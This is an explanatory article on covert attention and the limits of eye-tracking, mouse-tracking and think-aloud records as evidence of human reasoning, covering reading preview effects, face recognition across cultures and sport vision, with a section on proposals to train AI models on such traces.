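# Covert attention and what gaze, mouse movements and spoken thoughts reveal about human reasoning

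## What behavioral traces record and why people want to train models on them

A behavioral trace is a record of what a person does while solving a task, such as where they look, where they move the cursor and what they say aloud. Psychologists have collected these records for decades to study how people read, search pictures and make choices. AI researchers now want to train models on them, hoping that a model that learns how people work toward an answer will do better, or behave more like a person, than one that learns only the answers. How well this can work depends on how much of a person's reasoning the trace captures.

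### What the eyes pick up

When people look at a page or a scene, their eyes rest on one place for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade). In *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*, MacInnes, Jóhannesson and colleagues (2020) put the rate at roughly three jumps a second during a search of a complex scene. The eyes have to jump because only the fovea, a small patch at the center of the retina, sees fine detail. The fovea covers 1% or less of the retina but accounts for half of the visual cortex, according to *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, a review by Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022) of 60 studies of driving, walking and flying. Vision away from the point of gaze is called peripheral vision, and the zone just outside the fovea is called the parafovea.

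Peripheral vision is less sharp and slightly worse at color, but its most noticeable limit is crowding, which makes objects hard to identify when they are near each other. A letter off to one side may be legible alone but unreadable when other letters flank it. People can still grasp the gist of a scene at a glance, follow several moving objects at once, and judge the average size of a group of objects without looking at each one. Drivers can steer by peripheral vision alone. So people often have a choice between moving their eyes and relying on peripheral vision, and that choice varies with expertise, distraction and what they already know. Vater and colleagues therefore conclude that eye movements alone are a poor guide to what someone gathered from the periphery.

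### Attending without looking

People cannot process everything that reaches the retina, so they use attention to select some of it. In *Visual attention*, Woodman (2026) calls the feeling of taking in the whole scene at once an illusion. People usually attend to a thing by moving their eyes to it, which is called overt attention. Covert attention is attending to something without pointing the eyes at it. MacInnes and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Hermann von Helmholtz. He stared at a pinhole of light in a dark room while attending to a region off to one side, then lit the room with a brief flash. He could recognize letters in that region, but letters elsewhere were a blur.

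The standard modern version is a cueing experiment. Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, asked twelve volunteers to keep their eyes on the center of a screen and press a key as soon as any letter appeared. The letter appeared 7 degrees to the left or right (a fingernail at arm's length covers about one degree). Just before it, an arrow pointed to one side, and the arrow was right 80% of the time. On other trials, a plus sign replaced the arrow and gave no hint. People took 249 milliseconds on average to respond when the arrow had pointed to the correct side, 266 after the plus sign, and 297 when the arrow had pointed the wrong way. The plus-sign trials provide a baseline, which shows that a correct arrow sped up responses by 17 milliseconds and a wrong one slowed them by 31.

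Several details make other explanations less likely. People responded with a single key, so the arrow could not have primed one hand over the other. Telling them which letter to expect, rather than where, did not help. In a harder version where people had to choose between two responses, they were still faster at the expected place and made no more mistakes there. Eye movements could also have made people faster, but when the group monitored them in an earlier run of the design, movements of more than one degree occurred on under 4% of trials and made no difference to the result. In later experiments, the group relied mostly on instructions and training to keep people's eyes still. Later work has found the same basic pattern, including *Alpha-band fluctuations represent behaviorally relevant excitability changes*, where people were again fastest and most accurate after correct cues.

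An eye tracker running during such a trial would record a steady gaze at the center of the screen, even though the person was using the arrow to shift attention toward a place some distance away. The experimenters knew about this shift only because they varied where the letter appeared and timed the response. Posner, Cohen and Rafal used this approach in *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, inferring covert attention from how efficiently people detect things at one place compared with others. Researchers have since added other measures, such as brief probes and changes in pupil size.

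Covert attention sped up the detection of a flash or a letter about equally at any distance from the fovea, but Posner and colleagues noted that it does not make up for the poor acuity of the outer retina. People still have to look directly at something to see it in fine detail, which is a large part of why gaze records are useful.

### The eye-mind assumption

In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed the eye-mind assumption, which holds that a reader's eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. In its strict form, the assumption is that readers process only the word they are looking at, and that the time they spend on a word measures how much processing it needs.

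In *Real Reading Behavior*, Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter recorded 14 students reading 15 short passages from the science pages of *Newsweek* and *Time*. The students looked at almost every word, and they looked longer at long or rare words and at the more important parts of the text. The team then built a computer model of reading that moved to the next word only after it had finished with the present one. Their principle was that "a person can read only what he looks at", but they had to allow an exception because readers sometimes skipped short words such as "the", "of" and "and". In the model, expectation and peripheral vision could together produce a confident guess at a skipped word, which meant that readers could use some words without ever fixating on them.

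The best argument for the assumption came from studies of the moment before a saccade, when attention shifts to where the eyes are about to go and people see things there better. They seem unable to prevent this shift. Casteau and Smith (2019), in *Associations and Dissociations between Oculomotor Readiness and Covert Attention*, describe experiments in which it happened even when people expected the test item on the opposite side. Attention and eye movements also draw on overlapping brain areas. In monkeys, stimulating a region that controls saccades improved perception even when the current was too weak to move the eyes. If attention shifts with every eye movement, then a list of fixations looks a lot like a list of what the person attended to.

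Even if attention and eye movements are perfectly coupled, a gaze record is not quite a record of attention, because attention reaches the target before the eyes do. According to *The spread of presaccadic attention depends on the spatial configuration*, the effect on vision is strong in the last 150 milliseconds before the eyes move. At three saccades a second, that means the tracker records a different place from the one the person is attending to for close to half of the time between saccades. The 150-millisecond figure comes from laboratory displays, so the share in ordinary viewing may differ.

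A saccade to something is decent evidence that the person attended to it, but attention is much weaker evidence that a saccade will follow, since people can hold their eyes still, as Posner's volunteers did. Covert attention does bias eye movements toward the attended place. eLife's *In the corner of your eye*, a summary of experiments by Goldstein and colleagues, reports that people needed about 30 milliseconds less to program an eye movement toward a place they were already watching covertly than to program one away from it, and that they could quickly override this bias.

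The premotor theory links attention tightly to eye movements by treating covert attention as an eye movement that a person has planned and then withheld. Casteau and Smith conclude that the theory is wrong for attention that people direct on purpose but may still be right for attention that a sudden event captures. The theory predicts that planning a saccade is enough to shift attention. In an experiment by Raymond Klein, people prepared a saccade to one side and on occasional trials had to cancel it and press a key when something appeared. They were no faster at noticing things on the side they had prepared for. Casteau and Smith also discuss a patient with brain damage who could make accurate eye movements to the left, with the usual boost to vision beforehand, but could not attend to the same place while keeping the eyes still.

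The dispute is of limited importance for gaze records. Even if the premotor theory is right, a saccade that someone plans but never makes adds no fixation to the record.

The eyes can even land where attention was not directed. When two possible targets are close together, a saccade sometimes lands between them. Wollenberg, Deubel and Szinte (2018) tested vision at that landing point just before the eyes moved and did not find the improvement that usually precedes a saccade (*Visual attention is not deployed at the endpoint of averaging saccades*).

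### Two mismatches and how to expose them

Gaze and thought can therefore come apart in two ways. A person may use information without ever looking at it, or look at something and make no use of it. Patients with visual neglect, who fail to notice things on one side after brain damage, give a stark example of the latter. In a study that Casteau and Smith review, objects on the neglected side drew involuntary eye movements on 45% of trials, and the patients noticed the object on only about half of those. (The study did not report how far the eyes moved, so some of the movements may have fallen short.)

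An experimenter cannot detect either mismatch from the gaze record alone and has to intervene. A person uses a piece of information if it affects their answer. To test this, the experimenter changes or removes that piece, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the answer or its timing changes. If people answer differently after a change to something they never fixated, they were using it. If they fixate something for a full second and answer the same way whatever it contains, they probably were not using it. This null result is weaker evidence, because when the same fact is available in two places, removing one may change nothing even though the person normally relies on it.

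Eye trackers make a precise version of this test possible. In a gaze-contingent display, a computer redraws the screen many times a second around the point where the viewer is looking, so the experimenter can control what the viewer sees at the center of gaze and outside it. MacInnes and colleagues hid a grid of 24 symbols, something like invented traffic signs, behind a gray mask. People saw the symbols through a soft-edged round window, 5 or 9 degrees wide, that moved with their gaze. The fovea gets the same view through either window, so any advantage of the wider one has to come from the extra ring it reveals. People found their answers about 0.09 seconds faster with the wider window, on searches that took 2.6 seconds or more. The gain is small, and a record of fixation positions would not show that it came from the extra ring.

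In other blocks the window followed a mouse, so people could look at one part of the opening while it moved toward another. They did separate their gaze from the mouse somewhat, but this slowed them by about a third of a second. Separating attention from gaze therefore doesn't always help, although an earlier task from the same group had shown a benefit.

Experimenters can also remove what the person is looking at. In *Reading Disappearing Text*, each word vanished 60 milliseconds after the reader's eyes landed on it. Readers still kept their eyes longer on the spot where a rare word had been than on the spot where a common one had. This strongly supports a modest eye-mind link, in which how long the eyes stay on a word depends on how hard it is to process and not just on how long it takes to see. It does not show that readers process only the word they are fixating.

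The same test applies to cursor records and to think-aloud, a method in which people say their thoughts while they work. Both methods also risk reactivity, in which the way a task is recorded changes how people do it. People may work differently when they have to uncover each fact with a mouse or talk through each step.

### From recording people to training models

Most training of AI models on human data uses finished products such as text, image labels and choices. Process supervision also trains a model on the steps that lead to an answer. Its best-known use is in mathematics, where a grader scores each line of a solution. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what brain science might offer AI safety, proposed extending process supervision to brain recordings and to "rich behavioral data" from cognitive science, including gaze. Trace imitation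 trains a model to reproduce the recorded human trace itself.

The main reason the survey gives for training models on behavioral traces is that different reasoning processes can produce the same behavior. A model can copy what people do by using a shortcut, then fail badly when conditions change. The survey gives the example of an image classifier that labels a cow standing on sand as a camel because it relied on the background. The hope is that a model trained to give more weight to the parts of a picture people look at would rely on the cow instead. The survey also points to tasks that people do well but explain badly, such as avoiding a car accident or sensing that a conversation has gone wrong. Nobody can write out the steps of these tasks for a model to learn from. Even when people can write out their steps, collecting them is tedious and expensive.

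They offer a more specific argument for gaze. Vision is much sharper in the fovea, so gaze patterns indicate which features and objects people use to make visual judgments. This extends the eye-mind assumption from reading to pictures. It is reasonable as a claim about tendencies, but both mismatches can make it wrong about any particular fixation. That matters for training because a model gets its data one fixation, or one map of fixations, at a time.

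Mineault and colleagues warn that process data can be "ripe for biases due to failures in metacognition". Metacognition is a person's knowledge and monitoring of their own thinking, and someone who is wrong about how they reached an answer will supply the wrong steps. They suggest having software generate the steps and people curate and relabel them, since judging a label is easier than producing one. The warning applies most to spoken and written reports. Part of the appeal of gaze data is that it doesn't depend on self-report, but eye tracking would miss covert attention even if people had perfect self-knowledge.

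A newer version of the proposal names all three kinds of trace. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, want large collections of eye-tracking, mouse-tracking and think-aloud data, and they set out the reasoning with three variables. X is what goes on in the brain, Y is the ordinary training data it produces, such as text, and Z is other behavior, such as eye movements. Someone who observes both Y and Z should be able to estimate X better than someone who observes Y alone, provided that Z adds something new. If Y and Z depend on each other only through X, Bayes' rule gives

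p(X | Y, Z) ∝ p(X) · p(Y | X) · p(Z | X).

The last factor describes how thinking produces eye movements, so it should include the chance that a person uses an object through covert attention, without fixating it. If a trainer assumes that people use everything they fixate and ignore everything else, this factor will be wrong, and more data will reduce the uncertainty in the estimate of X without correcting the error.

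The paper acknowledges that whether this kind of supervision instills the missing abilities "is an empirical question", and it suggests a first test with about 500 hours of data before anyone scales up. It also says that think-aloud data has already been shown to help in fine-tuning, but the study it cites for this is about automated process supervision in mathematics, where software, not a person thinking aloud, judged each step.

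The same paper expresses the hope that models will become more similar to people, more interpretable and better at generalizing. These are different aims, and a trainer would do well to treat them separately. If the aim is better answers, a trace only needs to be a useful hint. A gaze map that misses half of what people used could still steer a model away from relying on sandy backgrounds. Accuracy on new problems shows whether the training worked.

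Another aim is human-like behavior. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) shows that features of how a task was done still distinguished people from AI agents when both performed equally well, so good answers don't guarantee human-like behavior. The paper also tests Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 experiments to predict what people decide. For gaze, the measure of human-likeness is gaze alignment, which is how closely human fixations match the image locations that a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and produces text) cites or weights. Training a model to imitate traces serves this aim directly, and the model can score well on gaze alignment by reproducing fixations on things people never used.

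Human-like reasoning is the most ambitious aim and the one most affected by the gap between gaze and thought. It requires the model's answer to depend on the same information as the person's, including anything the person took in through peripheral vision. Matching fixations cannot show this. The experimenter would have to change the same detail for the person and the model, then check whether both answers change.

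## Reading: words used before the eyes reach them

Readers routinely use part of a word before their eyes reach it. Most of the evidence comes from the boundary paradigm, which the psychologist Keith Rayner introduced in 1975 and which uses a display that changes depending on where the reader is looking.

### Rayner's boundary experiment

In the sentence "The hikers photographed a brown bear by the river", let the target word be "bear". The computer sets an invisible boundary just before the target. While the reader's eyes are to the left of the boundary, a preview appears in the target's place. On some trials the preview is "bear" itself (a valid preview), and on others it is a useless letter string such as "txvu" (an invalid one). While the reader looks at "brown", the preview is in the parafovea. The eyes then jump to the right, and as they cross the boundary the computer replaces the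 preview with "bear". Vision blurs during this jump, called a saccade, so readers rarely notice the change. By the time the eyes land, the screen shows the same sentence on every trial, and the tracker times how long they stay on "bear".

If people spend less time on "bear" after a valid preview, then what they saw of that place while looking at "brown" must have made a difference. Researchers call this difference the preview benefit:

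preview benefit = time on target after an invalid preview − time on target after a valid preview

An ordinary gaze record of either trial would list a fixation on "brown" and then one on "bear", with no sign that the reader had started processing "bear" before looking at it.

Vasilev and Angele (2016), in *Parafoveal preview effects from word N + 1*, pooled results from 93 boundary experiments. On average, valid previews shortened the first fixation on the target by 26 milliseconds. They shortened gaze duration, the total time the eyes spend on a word before leaving it, by 40 milliseconds, to about 284. Previewing the word after next saved only about 5 milliseconds, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

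*Are Individual Differences in Reading Speed Related to Extrafoveal Visual Acuity* reports a similar result with a different display, in which people read through a window that moved with their gaze. Gaze duration averaged 388 milliseconds when they could see only the word they were fixating, 319 with a two-word window, and 318 in normal reading, so nearly all of the advantage came from seeing one extra word.

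### What readers pick up in advance

Experimenters use previews that partly match the upcoming word to find out what kind of information readers extract. "Bare" sounds like "bear", while "bean" looks similar but sounds different. If "bare" shortens the fixation on "bear" by more than "bean" does, readers must have picked up the sound. An early English experiment found an advantage of 20 milliseconds. Vasilev, Yates and Slattery (2019), in *Do Readers Integrate Phonological Codes Across Saccades?*, combined 27 experiments and found an advantage of about 4 milliseconds for alphabetic scripts and 6 to 14 for Chinese. Readers probably pick up some sound information from a word before looking at it, but much less than the early work suggested.

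Previews that share letters with the target help most, although Vasilev and Angele found only small differences between previews related by spelling, sound and meaning. The evidence on meaning is the most mixed. Rayner found that "puppies" was no better than "offices" as a preview for "kittens", and later English studies have found a benefit from related meanings only under certain conditions. German readers have shown a clearer benefit.

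How common a previewed word is can also affect how long readers look at the word that replaces it. Seelig, Risse and Engbert (2021), in *Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading*, analyzed a German experiment in which both kinds of invalid preview were real words. Before the target *Leser* (reader), for example, people saw either the common word *König* (king) or the rarer *Trick* (trick), which vanished before they could look directly at it. The first fixation on the target lasted 269 milliseconds after a rare preview and 244 after a common one, though the margin of error is wide, at 23 milliseconds either way.

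### Help from good previews or harm from bad ones

The subtraction does not show how much of the difference comes from the correct preview speeding up reading and how much from "txvu" slowing it down. Any slowdown from "txvu" would be counted as part of the preview benefit. Vasilev and Angele found signs of such a slowdown. In alphabetic languages, a row of X's affected gaze duration about 10 milliseconds more than an unrelated word did, though neither gives the reader any information about the target.

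Hutzler, Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of parafoveal masks with the incremental boundary paradigm*, looked for a more neutral comparison. They displaced about a fifth of the pixels in the correct preview, enough to make it useless, and compared it with the intact word. The intact preview gave a benefit of 45 milliseconds. They estimated that a comparison with the usual misleading letters would have given 55 to 85. People spent longer on the target when they had looked from closer to the misleading letters or had seen them for longer, as expected if those letters slow reading. But degrading the misleading letters made no reliable difference to time on the target, so it is uncertain how much they slow reading.

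Seelig and colleagues attribute far more of the effect to the method. In their simulations, only 4 to 6 milliseconds came from a real head start. The rest came from the swap, which disrupted the reader's next saccade and so prolonged the fixation. This is hard to reconcile with *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* (Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues, 2023). They analyzed eye movements from more than 100 people reading ordinary texts, where nothing on the screen changed. For each word, they calculated how well the reader could have identified it from the previous fixation. From this they derived a preview benefit about as large as in boundary experiments. Their figure is not decisive either, because they had to extrapolate to a reader with no preview at all, but it makes it unlikely that the benefit is mostly a side effect of the swap.

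### Words the eyes skip

Skilled readers skip about a third of words on average, but the rate varies a lot. In *Eye Movement Patterns in Natural Reading*, people reading a novel skipped 52% of words on the first pass.

People skip short words more than long ones and predictable words more than surprising ones. For example, a reader can easily predict "kite" after "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a" (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024, *Prediction in reading*). *Eye Movements and Word Skipping During Reading* (Rayner, Slattery and colleagues, 2011) varied both length and predictability, using words of 4 to 12 letters. Each affected skipping, and neither changed the effect of the other. Predictability mattered even for words too long to identify in full from the previous fixation, so people can skip a word based on partial information. But in *Effects of word predictability on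 eye movements during Arabic reading*, people skipped only 7% to 8% of the target words, whether or not they were predictable.

A skipped word leaves no fixation, so the gaze record cannot show whether the reader saw it, guessed it or missed it. Expectation seems to encourage a skip mainly when the letters in the parafovea fit the expected word. In *Eye movements and word skipping during reading revisited*, Drieghe, Rayner and Pollatsek (2005) found that people skipped a predictable word more often than a nonword that looked like it. If people had skipped on a guess alone, the two rates would have been the same. In *Reduced Capacity for Parafoveal Processing (ReCaPP) Leads to Differences in Prediction*, Fernandez and Allen (2025) describe an earlier experiment by Balota and colleagues, in which people skipped more when the preview was the expected word, or looked like it, than when it was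 something else.

An ideal reader would combine the two sources by Bayes' rule:

p(word | preview, context) ∝ p(preview | word) · p(word | context)

Heilbron and colleagues tested whether people use context to interpret the preview. Human eye movements fitted better with a reader who ignores context at that step, so people seem to use both sources without combining them in this way. This seems to conflict with Balota's result, possibly because ordinary text contains few words as predictable as "kite".

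The same analysis suggests that recognizing a word is not the main reason people skip it. A word's length and its distance from the previous fixation accounted for 94% of the variation in skipping that any of the measures could explain. Heilbron and colleagues suggest that the eyes mostly follow a simple rule of moving on to the next word-sized blob within range. Readers were more likely to go back to a skipped word if it had been hard to identify in advance, which suggests that they sometimes skip words they haven't recognized. A skip is therefore weak evidence that the reader had already recognized the word.

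### One fixation, more than one word

E-Z Reader and SWIFT are computer models of reading that differ on how attention gets ahead of the eyes. In E-Z Reader, the reader attends to one word at a time. Attention can move to the next word before the saccade to it begins, so a person briefly looks at "brown" while processing "bear". In SWIFT, attention covers several words, which the reader processes in parallel. A partly random timer starts each saccade, and difficult words delay it.

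Both parallel and serial models of reading can produce an effect as small as the 5 milliseconds that Vasilev and Angele found for the word after next, even though a parallel reader should process that word regularly and a serial reader only now and then. In simulations with E-Z Reader, attention reached the next word before the eyes did on 89% of trials, for 98 milliseconds, and the word after that on 20% of trials, for 69 milliseconds. Vasilev and Angele noticed that, to match the experiments, each millisecond of attention would have to save 0.39 milliseconds on the farther word but only 0.30 on the nearer one, which is odd because the farther word is harder to see. This counts slightly against E-Z Reader, but the estimate for the farther word is very uncertain.

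The models differ on what a fixation's duration measures. If E-Z Reader is right, a reader who fixates on "brown" for 250 milliseconds processes "brown" first and then "bear", and a researcher could in principle find when the switch happens. If SWIFT is right, the reader processes both words at the same time, so there is no switch to find, and some of the 250 milliseconds also reflects the random timer. Under either model, it is a mistake to attribute the whole fixation to "brown". Anyone who tunes a language model to human reading times, using one number per word, makes the same mistake.

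Seelig and colleagues' simulations show how the mistake could arise. SWIFT predicted almost no difference between common and rare previews when only the fixated word could delay its timer. Letting the neighboring word delay the timer too produced a difference of 12 to 14 milliseconds, about half of what people showed.

Skipping also makes it harder to tell which word a reader is processing. In *On forward inferences of fast and slow readers. An eye movement study*, slow readers spent 413 milliseconds on a word before skipping the next one and 379 milliseconds otherwise. Fast readers spent 226 and 216 milliseconds. Readers presumably used some of the extra time to process the skipped word, but a word-by-word record counts all of it as time spent on the word before.

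### Mindless reading

People can also move their eyes over a text without understanding it, which researchers call mindless reading. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people's minds wander for 20% to 40% of their reading time. Most studies detect mind wandering by interrupting readers and asking whether they were paying attention.

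Schad and colleagues (2012) tested for mindless reading without relying on self-report. They gave 30 high-school students 50 stories, about 17,500 words in all, and planted errors ranging from faults in single words or grammar to passages of gibberish. A student who read straight past an error had probably not been processing the text at that level. The team found no difference in gaze duration between mindless and attentive reading over the 10 to 20 words before each error.

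Other studies have produced conflicting results. When Reichle and colleagues (2010) had four people read all of *Sense and Sensibility*, gaze durations were longer during mindless reading. But across eight datasets, Mézière and colleagues found an average difference in gaze duration of only 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.16. Readers whose minds were wandering skipped slightly more words and made fewer fixations per word. The difference in fixations was 0.90 standard deviations, but that figure comes from only four datasets, whose results varied widely. Software trained to detect mind wandering from eye movements has reached accuracies of 59% to 74%, so eye movements contain some signs of mind wandering, but these are easy to miss.

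A better sign of mind wandering may be whether the time a reader spends on a word still depends on how common and predictable the word is. *Spontaneous Cognition and Epistemic Agency in the Cognitive Niche* reports that these usual effects seem to disappear when the mind wanders.

### What reading times measure well

When people are paying attention, reading times are a good measure of how hard words are to process. People look longer at rare words, at words the context did not lead them to expect, and at words they could not make out in advance. Heilbron and colleagues measured how unexpected each word was by its surprisal, using probabilities from the language model GPT-2:

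surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

On this logarithmic scale, a fall in probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 should slow a reader as much as a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Surprisal predicted reading times much better than the traditional measure, the share of volunteers who guess the word when asked to continue the sentence. That measure cannot distinguish between very unlikely words.

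More than 18% of the explained variation in reading times could be accounted for only by predictability and preview together, compared with 6% for skipping. The word's own properties, such as its frequency, mattered more than either. However, individual gaze durations are very noisy, and predictability alone accounted for less than 1% of their total variation. The effects become dependable only over many words and readers. They appeared in all three collections that Heilbron and colleagues analyzed and were about as large as in controlled experiments.

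## Faces, sport and driving: looking at one place to see another

Readers usually fixate a word after previewing it, but people recognizing a face, defending in soccer or driving may never fixate the things they are getting information from. They often look at a spot from which they can see several things at once, even though the spot itself can be almost irrelevant to the task.

### Eyes or nose

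Eye-tracking studies since the 1960s had found that people look at faces in a triangular pattern, mostly at the eyes and sometimes at the mouth. Researchers assumed the pattern was universal, although they had tested only Western adults. *Culture Shapes How We Look at Faces* (Blais, Jack and colleagues, 2008) compared 14 Western adults with 14 Chinese and Japanese students who had arrived in Glasgow about a week earlier. Participants memorized a series of faces, each shown for five seconds, and then tried to pick them out of a longer series. The familiar faces had a different expression the second time, so participants could not rely on matching photographs.

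The Western group looked mostly at the eyes and partly at the mouth, as expected, while the East Asian group looked more at the middle of the face, around the nose. Each group kept to its pattern whatever the race of the face, and even when they only had to sort faces by race, which took them about two fixations. The two groups recognized the faces equally well overall, although each did better with faces of its own race.

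If people recognize faces by the features they look at, these gaze records suggest that Westerners use the eyes and East Asians use the nose. That would be odd, because earlier work with Western volunteers had found that people need the eyes, and to some extent the mouth, to tell faces apart. Blais and colleagues warned that eye movements are not direct evidence of the mental representations people use, and suggested a follow-up that would control what people could see.

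Caldara, Zhou and Miellet (2010), in *Putting Culture Under the ‘Spotlight’ Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*, ran that experiment with 30 Western and 30 East Asian volunteers. Their gaze-contingent display blacked out the face except for a soft-edged window around the point of gaze. The window was 2, 5 or 8 degrees wide, on images about 15 degrees across. Ten people from each group used each size, and each person kept the same size throughout so that they had time to settle on a way of looking. Even the 2-degree window could show a whole eye, but only the 8-degree window showed the eyes and mouth to someone looking at the nose.

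| Window in the experiment by Caldara and colleagues | Visible from the nose | Where Westerners looked | Where East Asians looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | Neither eyes nor mouth | Eyes, partly mouth | Eyes |
| 5 degrees | Neither eyes nor mouth | Eyes, partly mouth | Eyes, partly mouth |
| 8 degrees | Both eyes and mouth | Eyes, partly mouth | Nose |

With the 5-degree window, the East Asian volunteers could still see the nose clearly by looking at it, but they moved their gaze to the eyes and mouth, so the nose was probably not what they wanted to see. When the 8-degree window let them see the eyes and mouth while looking at the nose, they went back to the middle of the face and did as well as the Westerners. In ordinary viewing, they probably look at the nose and take in the eyes and mouth with peripheral vision.

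The evidence here comes mostly from the 5-degree window, because with the 2-degree window both groups kept looking at the eyes but recognized faces no better than chance. The windows also changed the task a good deal. People made about 18 fixations or more on each face they tried to recognize, compared with about 5 in normal viewing, and the usual advantage for faces of one's own race disappeared. People who look at the eyes when they can see only a small patch of a face may rely on the eyes less when they can see all of it. A more direct test would leave the whole face visible, alter the eyes while the person looked at the nose, and check whether recognition got worse.

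The results count against one explanation of the cultural difference, that East Asians avoid looking at eyes out of politeness, because the volunteers looked at the eyes readily once they had to. In a separate study of facial expressions by Jack and colleagues, East Asian observers looked mostly at the eyes. According to the review *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?*, they were also poor at recognizing fear and disgust, perhaps because the eyes reveal little about expressions such as disgust. If so, where they looked limited the information they used in this study, and their gaze was a good clue to their mistakes.

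### The same features in different detail

Caldara's group then measured how much of the face people take in from each fixation. In *Mapping Face Recognition Information Use across Cultures* (Miellet, Vizioli and colleagues, 2013), people saw the real face only through a window that started at 2 degrees with every new fixation and widened by 1 degree every 25 milliseconds. They therefore saw more of the face the longer they kept their eyes still. Outside the window, they saw an average of all the faces, which helped them aim their next eye movement but gave no clue to who the person was.

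The 15 Western and 15 East Asian volunteers were each right on about 65% of trials. The team then filtered the images to mimic the loss of detail away from the point of gaze, and reconstructed what each group would have seen. The Westerners had picked up fine detail from the eyes and mouth, and the East Asians had picked up coarser information from the same features. This qualifies the earlier conclusion that everyone relies on identical information, since two people can take different information from the same feature. The reconstruction assumes that people hold a fixation until they have seen enough, but they may hold it for other reasons.

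One person can also switch between the two ways of looking. Miellet and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Western volunteers identified famous faces sometimes from what was at the center of their gaze and sometimes from what surrounded it, depending on where their first fixation landed. They often identified the same person in both ways.

Many studies have replicated the cultural difference itself, according to *Time Course of Cultural Differences in Spatial Frequency Use for Face Identification*, but *What is socially constructed about race?* points to others that found no difference in how people from different cultures look at faces. Gingras, Estéphan and colleagues (2023) got mixed results in *Differences in eye movements for face recognition between Canadian and Chinese participants*. In their first experiment, with 15 Swiss and 21 Chinese volunteers, the fixation maps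 showed only a trend in the usual direction. Across the work as a whole, Westerners looked more at the features, but the Chinese volunteers tended to look around the face rather than at its center. The team also had people read stories written with "I" or "we" and circle the pronouns, to put them in a more individualist or collectivist frame of mind, but this didn't change where they looked.

Five experiments by Or, Peterson and Eckstein (2015), summarized in *Eye movements and cultural variations*, complicate the findings of Blais's group. People's first fixation landed in about the same place, just below the eyes, whatever their ethnicity. People recognize faces quickly compared with how fast they can move their eyes, so recognition may depend largely on the first fixation. Blais's group analyzed everything people looked at over several seconds, so some of the difference they found may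 come from fixations that contributed little to recognition.

### Why people look just below the eyes

Most people first look at a part of the face that has no feature in it. Peterson (2012), in *A natural systems analysis of eye movements for face recognition*, recorded people's eye movements while they judged a person's identity, emotion or sex. On average, they looked toward the middle of the face, slightly below the eyes.

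To find out whether this mattered, Peterson and Miguel Eckstein had people make the same judgments while keeping their eyes on one assigned point. UCSB's article *To Get the Best Look at a Person's Face* reports that people did worse when they had to look at places such as the forehead or the mouth. So where people look affects their performance, even though the point they choose is bare skin.

Peterson and Eckstein explained this with a model called the foveated ideal observer. The model is "foveated" because its vision gets less sharp away from the point of gaze, like a person's, and an "ideal observer" because it makes the best possible use of what it does see. In simplified form, if the model fixates point f and gets the imperfect view v, it works out how probable each face is by Bayes' rule:

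p(face | v, f) ∝ p(v | face, f) · p(face)

It then picks the most probable face. Repeating this over many simulated views gives the model's accuracy for each fixation point, A(f), and the best place to look is the point where A(f) is highest:

f* = argmax A(f)

Looking directly at one eye gives a very sharp view of that eye but a poor view of the mouth. Moving the gaze down and toward the middle of the face loses a little detail in the eyes but brings the nose and mouth closer to the center of vision. Because the eyes are especially informative, the best place to look is still near them. The model's best points varied moderately between tasks and closely matched where people looked.

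The best place to look is an area more than a single point. *Initial eye gaze to faces and its functional consequence* reports a similar test with briefly shown faces, in which adults and adolescents, some of them autistic, had to look at one of five places. Their accuracy was 10% to 14% lower when they looked at the forehead or the mouth than when they looked at the eyes, the middle of the nose or the tip of the nose, and it did not differ reliably among those last three. This may be why the East Asian volunteers in Glasgow did no worse by looking at the nose.

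People also differ in where they first look on a face. *A preference to look closer to the eyes* (Chakravarthula and Eckstein, 2023) reports that about 90% look just below the eyes and the other 10% look closer to the mouth. They do the same when watching videos and in everyday life, where researchers have recorded the habit with portable eye trackers. Peterson found that people who look lower recognized faces as well as everyone else, and that each person did best when looking at their own preferred spot, which an average over many viewers would hide.

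The preferred spot may even reflect how a person's brain represents faces. Chakravarthula and Eckstein used an aftereffect in which staring at one face for a few seconds changes how the next one looks. Among 14 people who looked high on the face, the effect partly persisted when they fixated near the eyes on the first face and lower on the next. Among 11 who looked low, it did not persist when the fixation point changed in either direction. The groups were small and came from the extremes of 480 people screened, but the results suggest that gaze can reveal something about how people process a face, even when it isn't on a specific feature.

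The conference abstract *Age-Related Difference in Peripheral Information Benefits for Face Perception* describes a more direct test of how much people get from the rest of the face. The researchers asked 76 younger and 34 older adults to identify faces either through a window that showed only the area around the center of gaze or with a mask that hid that area. People did much better with the mask, though some of the advantage may come from area alone, since a small mask leaves more of the face visible than a small window does. *Distinct contributions of foveal and extrafoveal visual information to emotion judgments* reports that which part of the face reached the fovea made little difference to judgments of emotion. People's fixations still differed enough by emotion for the researchers to predict from them which expression was on the screen.

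However, peripheral vision is not a full substitute for looking directly. *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?* describes an experiment in which people remembered faces better when they looked directly at the eyes, but not when they attended to the eyes while looking elsewhere.

### The defender who watches the hip

Athletes face the same problem with less time and more moving things to track. A soccer player often looks at whoever has the ball while tracking teammates and opponents with peripheral vision. Vater and colleagues draw on an earlier review of sport to describe three strategies for choosing where to look.

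With a gaze anchor, a player keeps their eyes in one place and monitors other places using only peripheral vision. This avoids the brief loss of vision during a saccade. A martial artist who makes a saccade at the wrong moment may see a punch too late.

The visual pivot suits a player who needs fine detail from one of several places but doesn't yet know which. They look at a point from which their eyes can reach any of the places quickly, then make a saccade to the one they choose. They briefly lose vision during the saccade but then see that place sharply. Drivers may do something similar, using the car in front as a base from which to check elsewhere.

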